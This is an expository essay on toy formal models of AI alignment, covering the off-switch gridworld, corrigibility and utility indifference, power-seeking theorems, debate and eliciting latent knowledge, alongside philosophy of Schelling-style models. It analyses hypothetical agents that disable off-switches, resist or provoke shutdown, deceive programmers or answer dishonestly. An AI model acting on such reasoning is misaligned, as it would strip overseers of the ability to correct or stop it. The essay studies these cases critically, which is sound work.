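# Toy formal models of AI alignment proposals: when they clarify and when they mislead

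## What a toy formal model of an alignment idea is

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial systems pursue what their designers and users actually want. It is hard because developers have to steer a system with a stand-in for that goal, such as a score or a set of examples, and the system can do well on the stand-in while doing badly on the goal itself. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the stand-in and the goal.

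Many proposals for closing that gap concern machines more capable than any that existed when the proposals appeared, so researchers could not build such a machine to test them. They turned to toy models instead. A toy model is a very simple, highly idealized model used to learn about a more complicated system, called the target system. Its idealizations are assumptions that the modeller knows are false of the target system but makes to keep the model simple. A toy formal model is written in mathematics, so that one can prove or compute what follows from it.

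### Agents, rewards and a small decision

An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses among actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. If an action *a* can lead to outcomes *o* with probabilities *p(o | a)*, its expected utility is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p(o | a)* × U(*o*),

and an expected-utility maximizer always takes the action for which this sum is largest. When researchers write that such an agent "prefers" to stay on, or "has an incentive" to disable a button, they mean only that one sum is larger than another.

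A task that goes on over time can be modeled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function that gives a number to each state or action. The agent tries to collect a high total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The easiest Markov decision processes to picture are gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares in which an agent moves and acts.

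Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built one around an off-switch. Reaching the goal square earns 50 points and ends the episode, every step costs 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The short way to the goal runs through a square where, half the time, an interruption stops the agent and holds it in place until the episode ends, while it goes on losing a point per step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, at the price of a longer walk. Suppose, for illustration, that the short way takes 7 steps and the way over the button takes 13. The expected totals are then

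- short way: 0.5 × (50 − 7) + 0.5 × (−100) = −28.5
- over the button: 50 − 13 = 37

A reward-maximizing agent therefore disables its own off-switch, and it would do so even if the detour took 78 steps. The reward function contains no term for staying switched on, so the agent does this only because interruption would lower its reward.

Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that does not press the button, so they graded behaviour with a second function, hidden from the agent, that matches the reward only in episodes without an interruption. In those episodes the short route scores 43 and the longer one 37. They concede in a footnote that this grade only approximates the idea of an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. It can fail, for example, if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

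### From an idea to a claim about real systems

In work of this kind, a researcher starts from an informal idea, writes a formal model of it, proves or computes a result in the model, and then makes a claim about real AI systems.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) took all four steps in the ten pages of *Corrigibility*. Their informal idea was that people should be able to switch a machine off. This is a crude case of corrigibility, which means accepting, and not working against, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. In their model, an agent that maximizes expected utility acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The modellers' task is to combine two utility functions, one for ordinary work and one that favours shutting down, so that the agent obeys the button without trying to influence whether anyone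 presses it. Some of the theorems they proved about particular combinations were encouraging, and others were not.

Soares and colleagues mostly made modest claims about real systems. They offered "a small, formalized model" as a way to begin understanding corrigibility, and did not expect to fit literal buttons to real agents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) similarly treated the answers from a related research agenda, on mathematical models of agents, as "intuition pumps" for the time being. But Soares and colleagues ended with a firmer claim. They expected intelligent agents to have default incentives to deceive programmers whose goals differ from the agents' own, and expected those incentives to be hard to prevent, whatever framework eventually replaced theirs. The three-moment model cannot support that expectation, because the modellers assumed a utility maximizer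 from the start. The expectation rests on earlier, informal arguments by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

A formal model usually leaves out part of the idea it is meant to capture. Adam Shimi, a researcher trained in theoretical computer science, describes how this happens in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*. A researcher with a muddled but important concept rushes to a definition, is relieved to be back in mathematics, and from then on studies the definition without checking whether it fits the concept. Shimi admits to having done this with goal-directedness. Cleaner definitions inspire more confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Shimi still considers formalization invaluable, because an exact statement gives people something fixed to criticize.

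Two careful people can also formalize the same idea differently. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with the broader notion of a request and drops the ban on causing one. Thorstad sees no reason to object to an agent encouraging people to shut it down if its actions were about to end in catastrophe. Because the two definitions differ, a theorem about Thornley's agent may not hold for Thorstad's.

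Nearly every model of an alignment idea is a partial formalization, which makes some of the idea exact and leaves the rest in words or assumes it away. *Corrigibility* specifies exactly how the agent chooses, but it uses a symbol, Sh, for the final actions that count as shutting down, without defining which actions those are. Soares and colleagues note that taking these actions as given is unrealistic, and ask what a machine should do if the shutdown signal arrives while it is putting up a building. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it had started could keep parts of the machine running for days.

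*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement similarly. The paper models it as an oracle, a black box that takes a string of symbols and returns 0 or 1. In some versions the output is partly random, to reflect how fuzzy people's judgements are. This allows a proof of how few human judgements a procedure needs without a theory of how people judge, but the proof doesn't address how good those judgements are.

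Applying a model's result to a real system requires transfer assumptions, which are claims that are not proved inside the model but must be true for the result to hold of the real system. Much of Thorstad's paper is about identifying such assumptions. One familiar argument is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will tend to resist shutdown. Thorstad points out that extending this argument to a danger of existential catastrophe requires assuming that the systems are well described as maximizing goals. It also requires assumptions about their whole set of goals and how those goals are weighted, because a system might also value human preferences, which could conflict with self-preservation. And the argument has to hold in situations where the system's own actions would cause a catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would itself frustrate many of the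 goals a system might have. Thorstad argues that people who draw the conclusion have not adequately stated or defended these premises, but does not show that the premises are false.

### Three kinds of failure

A formal argument about alignment can go wrong in three different ways, and critics do not always say which one they mean.

The most obvious way a formal model can fail is that its proof is wrong. Cryptographers have relied on security proofs for decades and have found mistakes in many of them, including some by leading researchers. Computer checking is now a good defence against such mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote out one of their main theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. Such a check establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions capture anything worth caring about.

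A proof about a toy model can be correct even when the model's definition of a concept doesn't match the ordinary one. Soares and colleagues proved that, with one way of combining the two utility functions, the agent will not give up any ordinary utility to change the chance that someone presses the button. The proof rules out only manipulation in which the agent gives up utility to change a probability, and Soares and colleagues warn that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation in the ordinary sense. They then describe an agent with the same utility function that builds a small arm to press its own button whenever a coin toss comes out badly.

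The remaining kind of failure is reading too much into a correct theorem about a reasonable definition. In 2019 Alex Turner proved results connecting power, roughly an agent's ability to achieve goals in general, with what optimal policies do, and took them to show that optimal agents tend to seek power. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a mistake in this interpretation, which Turner explains in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* with a choice of schooling. College leads to either of two careers. Trade school leads to a third and still allows college afterwards, so it keeps more options open. But if every way of rewarding the three careers is equally likely, one of the two college careers is best two times in three, and then the best plan is to go straight to college. So even if an option gives agents more power, most optimal agents won't necessarily choose it. Turner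 knew of no incorrect proof, but wrote that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought".

The remedy in that case was to soften the prose and then prove a better result. *2019 Review Rewrite*, from late 2020, states that the original relationship does not hold in general and replaces it with sufficient conditions. Softening the prose would not have dealt with the coin and the arm, which require a better account of manipulation.

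### The proposals

Five of the best-known cases are proposals for making AI systems safer, and the last is a family of results about a danger.

- Utility indifference adjusts a utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button.
- The off-switch game, due to Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that is unsure what its human wants and may for that reason do best by letting the human switch it off.
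- An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent changes the world compared with some reference course of events, often the one in which the agent does nothing.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted range of actions, its base distribution, instead of taking the single best; *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens this to drawing from a large heap of apples of which only one is rotten.
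- In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who is right; the original theory, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes, gave the debaters unlimited computing power.
- The power-seeking theorems state conditions under which most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open.

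### Formal models, small experiments and the systems of 2026

Machine-learning researchers also use "toy model" in a different sense. Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, sorts research by whether the neural network is simple or complex and whether the data are, and counts everything except a complex network on complex data as a toy model. Much of this research is experimental, with researchers training a small network and observing what it does. They have to find out how the trained network makes its choices, whereas theModeller of a toy formal model stipulates how the agent chooses.

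A gridworld can serve both purposes. The comparison of −28.5 with 37 is arithmetic, and it holds for any agent that maximizes expected reward on that grid. A trained network's behavior there has to be measured, and it could turn out differently, for instance if training never led the network to the button. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms of the day, A2C and Rainbow, on their grids. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly on the hidden grades wherever those differed from the visible reward. Liu reports the usual complaint about such work, that what happens in the toy may not happen in the real system, or may happen there for entirely different reasons. This complaint applies to formal models too. Leike and colleagues regarded their grids as minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a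 simple setting is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one.

The agents in most of the older formal models have a utility or reward function that somebody wrote down. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers first train a large neural network on a vast body of text and other data, using an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the network's connections when it makes mistakes. They then refine the network, in part by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs they can verify as correct. To turn the network into an agent, they connect it to tools such as a web browser and a memory, and the user often supplies the goal in ordinary language.

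Nobody in this process writes a utility function for the finished system. The gridworld calculation assumes a policy that earns the most points, but in training, reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to change the network. Researchers still have to discover what goals, if any, the resulting network pursues. Turner came to think this difference made the early power-seeking work irrelevant. In a 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because its picture of what reward functions do was unrealistic. Turner added that follow-up work had treated them more realistically.

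To apply one of the older models to a 2026 system, we have to assume at least that the trained network behaves enough like a maximizer of some utility function. Thorstad points to recent philosophical work that challenges this assumption. Debate is less open to this objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote their model with language models in mind and set out what each part represents. When a debater consults the oracle, that represents a trained network predicting how a person would answer. When the judge consults it, that represents asking an actual person. Their main condition is instead that the debaters can write out their reasoning so that people, given enough time and care, could have judged whether it was right.

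## What philosophers and alignment researchers say simple models are for

Alignment researchers, like astronomers and economists, draw conclusions from models they know to be false. Astronomers compute the Earth's orbit as though the Sun had no other planets, and economists model markets with only two kinds of trader. Philosophers find this puzzling because most of them hold that an explanation has to be true, or nearly true, whereas a toy model is deliberately false. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, imagine a sceptic asking whether such models are more than "mathematized science fiction".

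Much of the discussion is about one example from social science, a model of residential segregation that anyone can run with a handful of coins.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation could result from people's separate choices about where to live. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed two kinds of counter, stars and zeros, at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A counter's neighbours were the counters on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them were its own kind, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square where at least half would be. Each move changed the neighbourhoods the counter left and joined, which could leave other counters with too few neighbours of their own kind, so he continued until no counter needed to move.

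At the start, 43 of the 138 counters had too few neighbours of their own kind. On average, 53% of a zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of a star's were stars. By the end of one run, those shares had risen to about 83% and 80%, and the share of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 10% to about 40%. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order, they separated even more sharply. Many evenly mixed patterns, such as alternating diagonals, would have given every counter enough neighbours of its own kind, but the moves did not lead to them.

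The threshold matters more than many retellings suggest. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a threshold of about 30%, and the economist Robert Sugden, whose *Credible Worlds* (2000) defends models like this one, ran a computer version and found sharp segregation even under quite weak demands. But Schelling's own results were milder. He called the segregation "slight" when the demand was about one-third, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, and the ratio rose to more than four to one when the demand was one-half. The form of the demand also matters. When Schelling required three like neighbours on the eight surrounding squares, whatever was on the other five, just over 75% of neighbours ended up alike. Schelling worked by hand on a few boards, and the disagreement may result from details of the set-up. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) lists seven features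 that modellers can easily vary, including the population density, the starting layout and the rule for choosing a new home.

Schelling's checkerboard model refutes the idea that sharp segregation can only come from deliberate policy or from people who insist on living apart, but it doesn't explain why any real city is segregated. Schelling left out organized discrimination and the economic process that separates poor from rich, and conceded that both might matter more than his subject on grounds of civil rights and social equity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model but writes that it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America arose.

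Schelling also warned that one usually cannot infer people's motives from the overall pattern. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010) strengthened that warning in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, using similar models in which the agents preferred to be in the minority. As long as the agents cared about the make-up of their wider community, they still tended to end up segregated. So segregation can arise whether people want neighbours like themselves or would rather be outnumbered.

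### Reasons for leaving things out

Michael Weisberg, one of the philosophers behind that study, had earlier sorted idealizations by the modeller's reason for making them. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) reports that thirty years of literature had produced little agreement about what idealization is or what justifies it. Weisberg suggests that several different practices are all called idealization.

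Galilean idealization means simplifying a model with the intention of correcting it later. An astronomer can easily calculate the Earth's orbit as an ellipse by ignoring the Moon and the other planets, then add them to get a more accurate orbit. Soares and colleagues use this method in part of *Corrigibility*. They start with a button that is either pressed or not and a fixed score for shutting down, and say they will relax both assumptions later, but they never relax the assumption that the agent maximizes expected utility.

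In minimalist idealization, the modeller keeps only the main causes and has no plan to put the rest back. For example, one can derive the law relating a gas's pressure to its volume by assuming, falsely, that the molecules never collide with one another. Minimalists read this assumption as a way of saying that collisions make no difference to the law. Soares and colleagues seem to be making a minimalist claim when they write that the shutdown scenario exhibits the problems of corrigibility "in miniature". This is a strong claim, because it commits them to the view that whatever they left out is not part of the core difficulty.

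A scientist may also keep several models of the same thing, each distorted in its own way and each useful for something, without expecting to merge them. Schelling's paper is somewhat like this. Besides the board model, it contains one in which people are spread along a line and another in which everybody inside a fixed boundary shares the same neighbourhood.

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each practice of idealization needs its own justification. The right reply to the complaint that real AI systems are nothing like the agents in the models therefore depends on the practice. A modeller who intends to correct the model later can accept the complaint and treat it as a list of things to fix, but a minimalist has to show that the missing feature makes no difference. Alignment papers seldom state which defence applies, so readers often have to guess from how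 a paper treats each assumption.

Correcting an idealization later is also hard when nobody knows what the finished system will look like. But Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers have asked too much by requiring that a modeller be able to reverse an idealization completely. Using examples from physics, they describe more modest procedures, which need not produce a fully realistic model but still show how the simple one can support inferences about the world. An alignment researcher could hardly write down a fully realistic version of the shutdown model, but could let the agent build other agents and check whether the result still holds.

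### Embedded and autonomous models

Reutlinger and colleagues ask whether a toy model has a well-tested theory behind it. They call such a theory a framework theory, and a model of one an embedded toy model. A model of the Sun with one planet is embedded because it obeys Newton's laws, which an astronomer can also use to add what is missing and estimate how much the answer will change. They argue that such a model, though false, can explain what actually happens because we know in what respects it is nearly true.

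An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. Schelling's board is their main example. Another is a model of incomes that the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko adapted from the theory of gases. Two people meet at random and pool their money. A random share ε of the pool, anything from none to all of it, goes to one of them, and the other takes the rest:

new *m*₁ = ε × (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

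new *m*₂ = (1 − ε) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

If two traders arrive with 30 and 70 and the random number ε is 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. After many such meetings in a large population, the distribution of money resembles in shape the distribution of incomes in many real economies. The equations imitate colliding molecules, and physicists have an excellent theory of those. But nobody has confirmed that theory for buyers and sellers, so Reutlinger and colleagues class the model as autonomous.

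They consider three ways to defend such a model as an account of what actually happens. One could promise to correct it later, but without a framework theory nothing would guide the corrections. One could say that the omitted factors make no difference, but income may well affect where people live. Or one could say that the model describes how people would tend to behave if nothing interfered. That defence works in physics because there are laws for combining one influence with another, but nobody has such laws for combining a mild preference about neighbours with the price of houses.

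Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some autonomous models, Schelling's included, provide only a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about without claiming that it does come about that way. They think such explanations are worth having because they can answer questions about what is possible, help students, and lead to better models. For example, later researchers let the people in the income model save part of their money before pooling the rest, and the new version fitted the data better. But adding too much detail can make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström modelled youth unemployment around Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people based on real demographic records, and Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anybody can hold such a model in mind well enough to understand anything through it.

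Most alignment models do not count as embedded when the target system is a large trained network. Reutlinger and colleagues require an embedded model to rest on a theory that is well confirmed for the systems in question, and the income model fails that requirement even though its mathematics is sound. Most alignment models fail it for the same reason. The shutdown problem and the off-switch game use expected-utility theory, and the power-seeking theorems use the theory of Markov decision processes. Both theories are mature mathematics, but nobody has established that large trained networks choose as expected-utility maximizers do. There is also no well-tested theory of how these networks depart from that ideal, which a modeller would need in order to add the missing complications in the right proportions.

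What a simple model can show depends on the system it represents. If that system is a small program that computes the best policy for a gridworld and then follows it, the theory of Markov decision processes describes it exactly, and theorems about optimal policies apply to it. Debate is a mixed case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs and applies to trained networks as it does to any other program. But no comparable theory describes the human judges their oracle represents.

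Reutlinger and colleagues also mention, but set aside, models that are more loosely connected to theory. One example is the MIT bag model, in which physicists picture a particle such as the proton as a hard sphere inside which quarks move freely. They did not derive this picture from the accepted theory of quarks, which is extremely hard to solve at low energies, but they can tell a story that connects the two. Researchers who describe a capable AI system as approximately an expected-utility maximizer are also telling a story, but they have no accepted theory to connect their model to.

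If that is right, a theorem in which a utility maximizer resists shutdown explains how an AI system could come to resist shutdown. We need observation to learn whether any system does resist, and whether the theorem gives the reason. Evidence from outside an autonomous model can show that its explanation is the actual one. Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that nothing in the model can show this by itself.

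### Three other accounts

Joshua Luczak's *Talk about toy models* (2017) argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. Its example is the Kac ring, a very simple model from statistical physics. Suppose 1,000 white balls are spaced around a circle, with marks on 100 of the gaps between them. At each tick, every ball moves one place clockwise and changes colour if it crosses a mark. If black and white balls always crossed marks in proportion to their numbers, the surplus of white over black would shrink by a fifth at every tick, from 1,000 to 800 to 640, and the colours would soon look evenly mixed, much as a gas spreads evenly through a room. But after 2,000 ticks every ball has crossed every mark twice, so the whole ring is white again.

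The assumption about proportions therefore cannot hold forever, and the rule of motion alone does not imply a steady approach to an even mixture. Physicists have used a similar assumption to reason about gases, and they can learn from the ring what that assumption adds without believing that the ring resembles a gas. Some alignment results are similar. Soares and colleagues learned something about their definition of manipulation from the button-pressing arm, so it does not matter that no such arm will ever exist.

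Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, argues that toy models represent real systems accurately if we interpret them properly, though they give up precision for generality. A photograph with inverted colours looks wrong, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn as much from it as from an ordinary print. Nguyen thinks Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation needs similar interpretation. In the model, segregation follows from almost any starting layout, but we should conclude only that a real city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour. Nguyen holds that this is true even of a city where something else keeps the neighbourhoods mixed.

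This seems right but incomplete, and it suggests a sensible way to phrase many alignment results. "Systems that maximize reward are susceptible to resisting shutdown" is easier to defend than "advanced AI will resist shutdown". But a real susceptibility may not be what caused a particular outcome. Smokers are susceptible to lung cancer, but a particular smoker's cancer may have come from asbestos. A statement about susceptibility also doesn't give a probability, and developers need at least a rough one to decide whether to release a system.

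Sugden concentrates on how we draw conclusions about the world from a model. Schelling's model shows that if people lived on checkerboards, came in exactly two colours, moved by the stated rule, and met the model's other assumptions, they would become segregated. Sugden points out that this is a theorem and has no empirical content. Schelling wants us to believe something far broader about real cities whose residents dislike being heavily outnumbered, which can't be deduced from the theorem. Sugden argues that we generalize from model cities to real ones by induction, much as we might generalize from a few real cities to the rest. Varying the assumptions (robustness analysis) helps, but it only lets us generalize from one model to other models. To generalize to real cities, we need the model to be credible, meaning that it describes a world that could have been real.

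To be credible in this sense, a model must be consistent, and its assumptions must also fit "what is known about causal processes in the real world", a requirement quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*. The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, identifies the similarity between the model world and the real world as the basis of the whole inference. People are most likely to disagree about this similarity, because there is no agreed measure of how much is enough.

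Sugden separates three inferences that start from the same model result, that a cause F produces an outcome R in the model:

- Explanation: F and R both occur in the real world, so F probably produces R there.
- Prediction: F occurs in the real world, so R probably does too.
- Abduction: R occurs in the real world, so F probably does too.

Schelling could observe segregated cities and people's discomfort about being outnumbered, so he could try to explain the segregation by the discomfort. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had no powerful utility-maximizing machines to observe, let alone any that resisted shutdown. They could only predict how such machines would behave, and their premise that future systems would be maximizers was itself a forecast.

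A researcher who sees a present-day system work around a restriction may be tempted to reason by abduction, concluding that the system has a long-term goal and is protecting it, because that is what happens in the models. The results of Muldoon and colleagues are a reason for caution, since they got much the same segregation from quite different motives. A network might likewise work around a restriction because it pursues a long-term goal, because its training rewarded finishing tasks, or because it is imitating something in its data.

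### What alignment researchers say they are doing

*Corrigibility* came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that for many years worked mainly on the mathematics of idealized agents. The paper's disclaimer about literal buttons reads like a description of what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls conceptual exploration, the study of a model's internal properties without asking how the model relates to the world. The rest of the paper partly fits that description. Soares and colleagues try several ways of combining two utility functions and say in advance that their attempts will "fail in enlightening ways".

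Soares and colleagues also try to make their model world credible, as Sugden argues Schelling does. Schelling discusses real cases, such as who sits with whom in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, and Sugden points out that this would be wasted effort if Schelling only wanted a counterexample to a theory. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The example has no role in any proof, but they use it to persuade readers that real optimizing processes find solutions their designers never considered. Sugden's later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, argues that the credible-worlds account captures much of scientific practice even where modellers regard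 their own work as conceptual exploration.

MIRI also studied agents with unlimited computing power, which no real machine will have. Nate Soares defended this in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He argued that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody knew how to write a program whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible, so a shortage of computing power could not be the only obstacle. He compared the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with enough time could play it perfectly, by searching every line of play to the end. Practical programs came later, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

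This is Galilean idealization, and it worked well in chess. Deep Blue still searched through possible moves, and its designers added shortcuts to the idealized method rather than replacing it. But nothing ensured that capable AI in general would develop the same way, and the large networks of 2026 were not made by cutting down an agent with unlimited computing power. The defence is also stronger when the idealization is used to identify problems than when it is used to support solutions. If a problem remains even with unlimited computing power, it is reasonable to suspect that the problem is conceptual. A solution that needs unlimited computing power is less informative, because the assumption may have removed what makes the problem hard. This is an obvious concern for the original theory of debate, which assumes computationally unlimited debaters.

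Paul Christiano, one of the originators of debate, describes a different approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks up an algorithm for training an aligned system, then looks for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he changes or drops the algorithm and starts again. The story doesn't have to be likely, because he wants an algorithm that works even in the worst case. This approach lets him reject many candidates on paper without waiting for an experiment.

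*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu later in 2021, applies the method at length. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. A thief might put a false picture in front of the lens. The system may have information that the picture is false, and the task is to train part of the system to answer questions truthfully. An obvious proposal is to train that part on questions whose answers people already know. In the failure story, it instead learns to predict what a person looking at the camera image would say, which gives the right answer in every training example. When the picture is false, it reports that the diamond is safe.

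The proposal was supposed to ensure honest answers, but the story describes a network that answers dishonestly and fits all the training data as well as an honest one would. This is a how-possibly explanation of a failure, and it can challenge the proposal without showing that training would produce such a network. Schelling made the same point about the checkerboard in a 1978 book that Sugden quotes, where he says that very simple demonstrations can discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that". The drawback is that this method rejects proposals that might nearly always work. When a proposal survives, we learn only that its critics have not yet thought of a story in which it fails.

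### What a simple model can be used for

*When scientists play* (Hangleiter, 2014), a thesis on three famous toy models, found that scientists use them to represent a type of phenomenon, explore a theory, teach, and support arguments that lead people to revise a hypothesis. In alignment, it is more useful to sort the uses by what has to be true outside the model for the result to matter.

- Finding a counterexample takes one case that falls under a general claim and contradicts it. The case can be as unrealistic as the claim allows. Schelling's board counts against anyone who says that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice, and not at all against someone who says that prejudice is what segregated Chicago.
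- Proving impossibility means showing that no design satisfying certain conditions can work. An engineer can always respond by breaking one of the conditions, so the result matters to the extent that the conditions are hard to give up.
- Showing possibility takes one design that works inside the model. This answers people who think that nothing could work. Somebody still has to find out whether the design can be built from real parts.
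- Giving a guarantee means proving that if certain assumptions hold, harm stays below some limit. The guarantee protects a real system only while every one of those assumptions is true of it, including at times when the system is under pressure to break them.
- Predicting requires that the cause in the model also operates in the real system, and that nothing the modeller left out is strong enough to cancel it. An autonomous toy model cannot establish either of these.

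## The shutdown problem and utility indifference

An agent that maximizes expected utility can usually achieve more running than switched off. Programmers can write a routine that halts the agent when they press a button, and this works for simple agents. But an agent that can rewrite its own code and work out what the routine does has a reason to delete it, as the entry *Utility indifference* in the online encyclopedia Arbital explains. The programmers would have to change the utility function so that keeping the routine scores better than deleting it. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function with this property and learned mostly from the ones that failed.

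### Act, observe, act again

In the three-moment model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again, perhaps by shutting down. When it chooses its first action, it already knows how it would respond to a press. The problem is the first action, which the agent can use to hide the button, mislead the programmers or build another machine.

Call the utility function for ordinary work N and the one that favours shutting down S. N is a first attempt and may well contain mistakes, which is why the programmers want a button. The combined function, U, has to meet five demands:

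1. If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes N.

The obvious way to combine N and S is to let U equal N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does, where S assigns a fixed utility *c* to shutting down and less to anything else. The agent's incentives then depend on *c*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary work is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 unit of utility to deceive them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utilities are as follows.

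| Payoff *c* for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues proved that, for manipulation of this kind, there is always a threshold for *c* below which the agent prevents the button press and another above which it causes one. Causing a press can be harmful, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate damage to make people press it.

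With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone as long as *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the penalty for manipulation is only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03. Only 10, the amount the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button, works however small the penalty becomes. Programmers can't just set *c* to this amount, because they may not know it in advance and it changes over time. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown, which gives it a reason to prevent it.

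### The correction term

Utility indifference lets the payoff adjust itself. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, had proposed the idea in an earlier technical report, and Arbital describes it as the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. In the three-moment model, with *a* for the agent's first action, it looks like this:

- if nobody presses: U = N
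- if somebody presses: U = S + *f(a)*

where *f(a)* = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*].

Here E[N | no press, *a*] means the average value of N when the agent does *a* and then sees no press. The correction term *f* adds the utility the agent could have expected from ordinary work and subtracts the utility it expects from S. The agent therefore expects the same utility from a press as from no press, whichever first action it takes.

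Soares and colleagues proved that this function has three desirable properties. The agent shuts down after a press, because *f* depends only on the first action and so can't affect the choice of the second. The agent will not give up any ordinary utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. And before it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes N and believes that nobody will press. Both of the flaws they later found follow from this last property.

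The first flaw concerns successors. Imagine that the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software to run the heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machines to a safe halt when somebody presses the button, or it could save a little effort and leave that out. Suppose the careful version yields 9.99 units of ordinary utility and the careless one 10. Suppose also that S rates the careless version as a disaster, worth −1,000 after a press, and the careful one 0. Then, if somebody presses, the agent expects

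- careful: 0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99
- careless: −1,000 + (10 − (−1,000)) = 10

The correction term fully offsets the utility lost in the disaster, so the agent doesn't make the effort to prevent it, even if skipping that effort saves only a millionth of a unit. Utility indifference therefore does nothing to meet the requirement about successors.

The problem with successors comes from the requirements themselves, not the particular formula. An agent that maximizes N and expects no one to press the button has no reason to use resources to keep the machines it builds stoppable. Requiring it to do so therefore conflicts with requiring it to otherwise maximize N exactly. Soares and colleagues ask how many resources an agent should devote to preserving shutdown, but have no answer. An agent that put this above everything else might use up its resources checking and rechecking that it could still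 stop. A different version of Armstrong's method avoids the problem with successors, but agents that use it act as though they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

### The coin and the arm

The second flaw is stranger. Suppose that N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and that the programmers have no plans to press the button. The agent can just watch the coin. Alternatively, it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Because of the correction term, the agent values each option at the average of N over the cases in which the button stays unpressed:

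- watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- build the arm: 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

Once the arm is in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so heads is certain given that nobody presses the button. The arm doesn't affect the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When it does, the button is pressed and the agent shuts itself down with nothing achieved. But the correction term gives the agent 10 in that case too, since 10 is the utility it expects when nobody presses the button, so it builds the arm.

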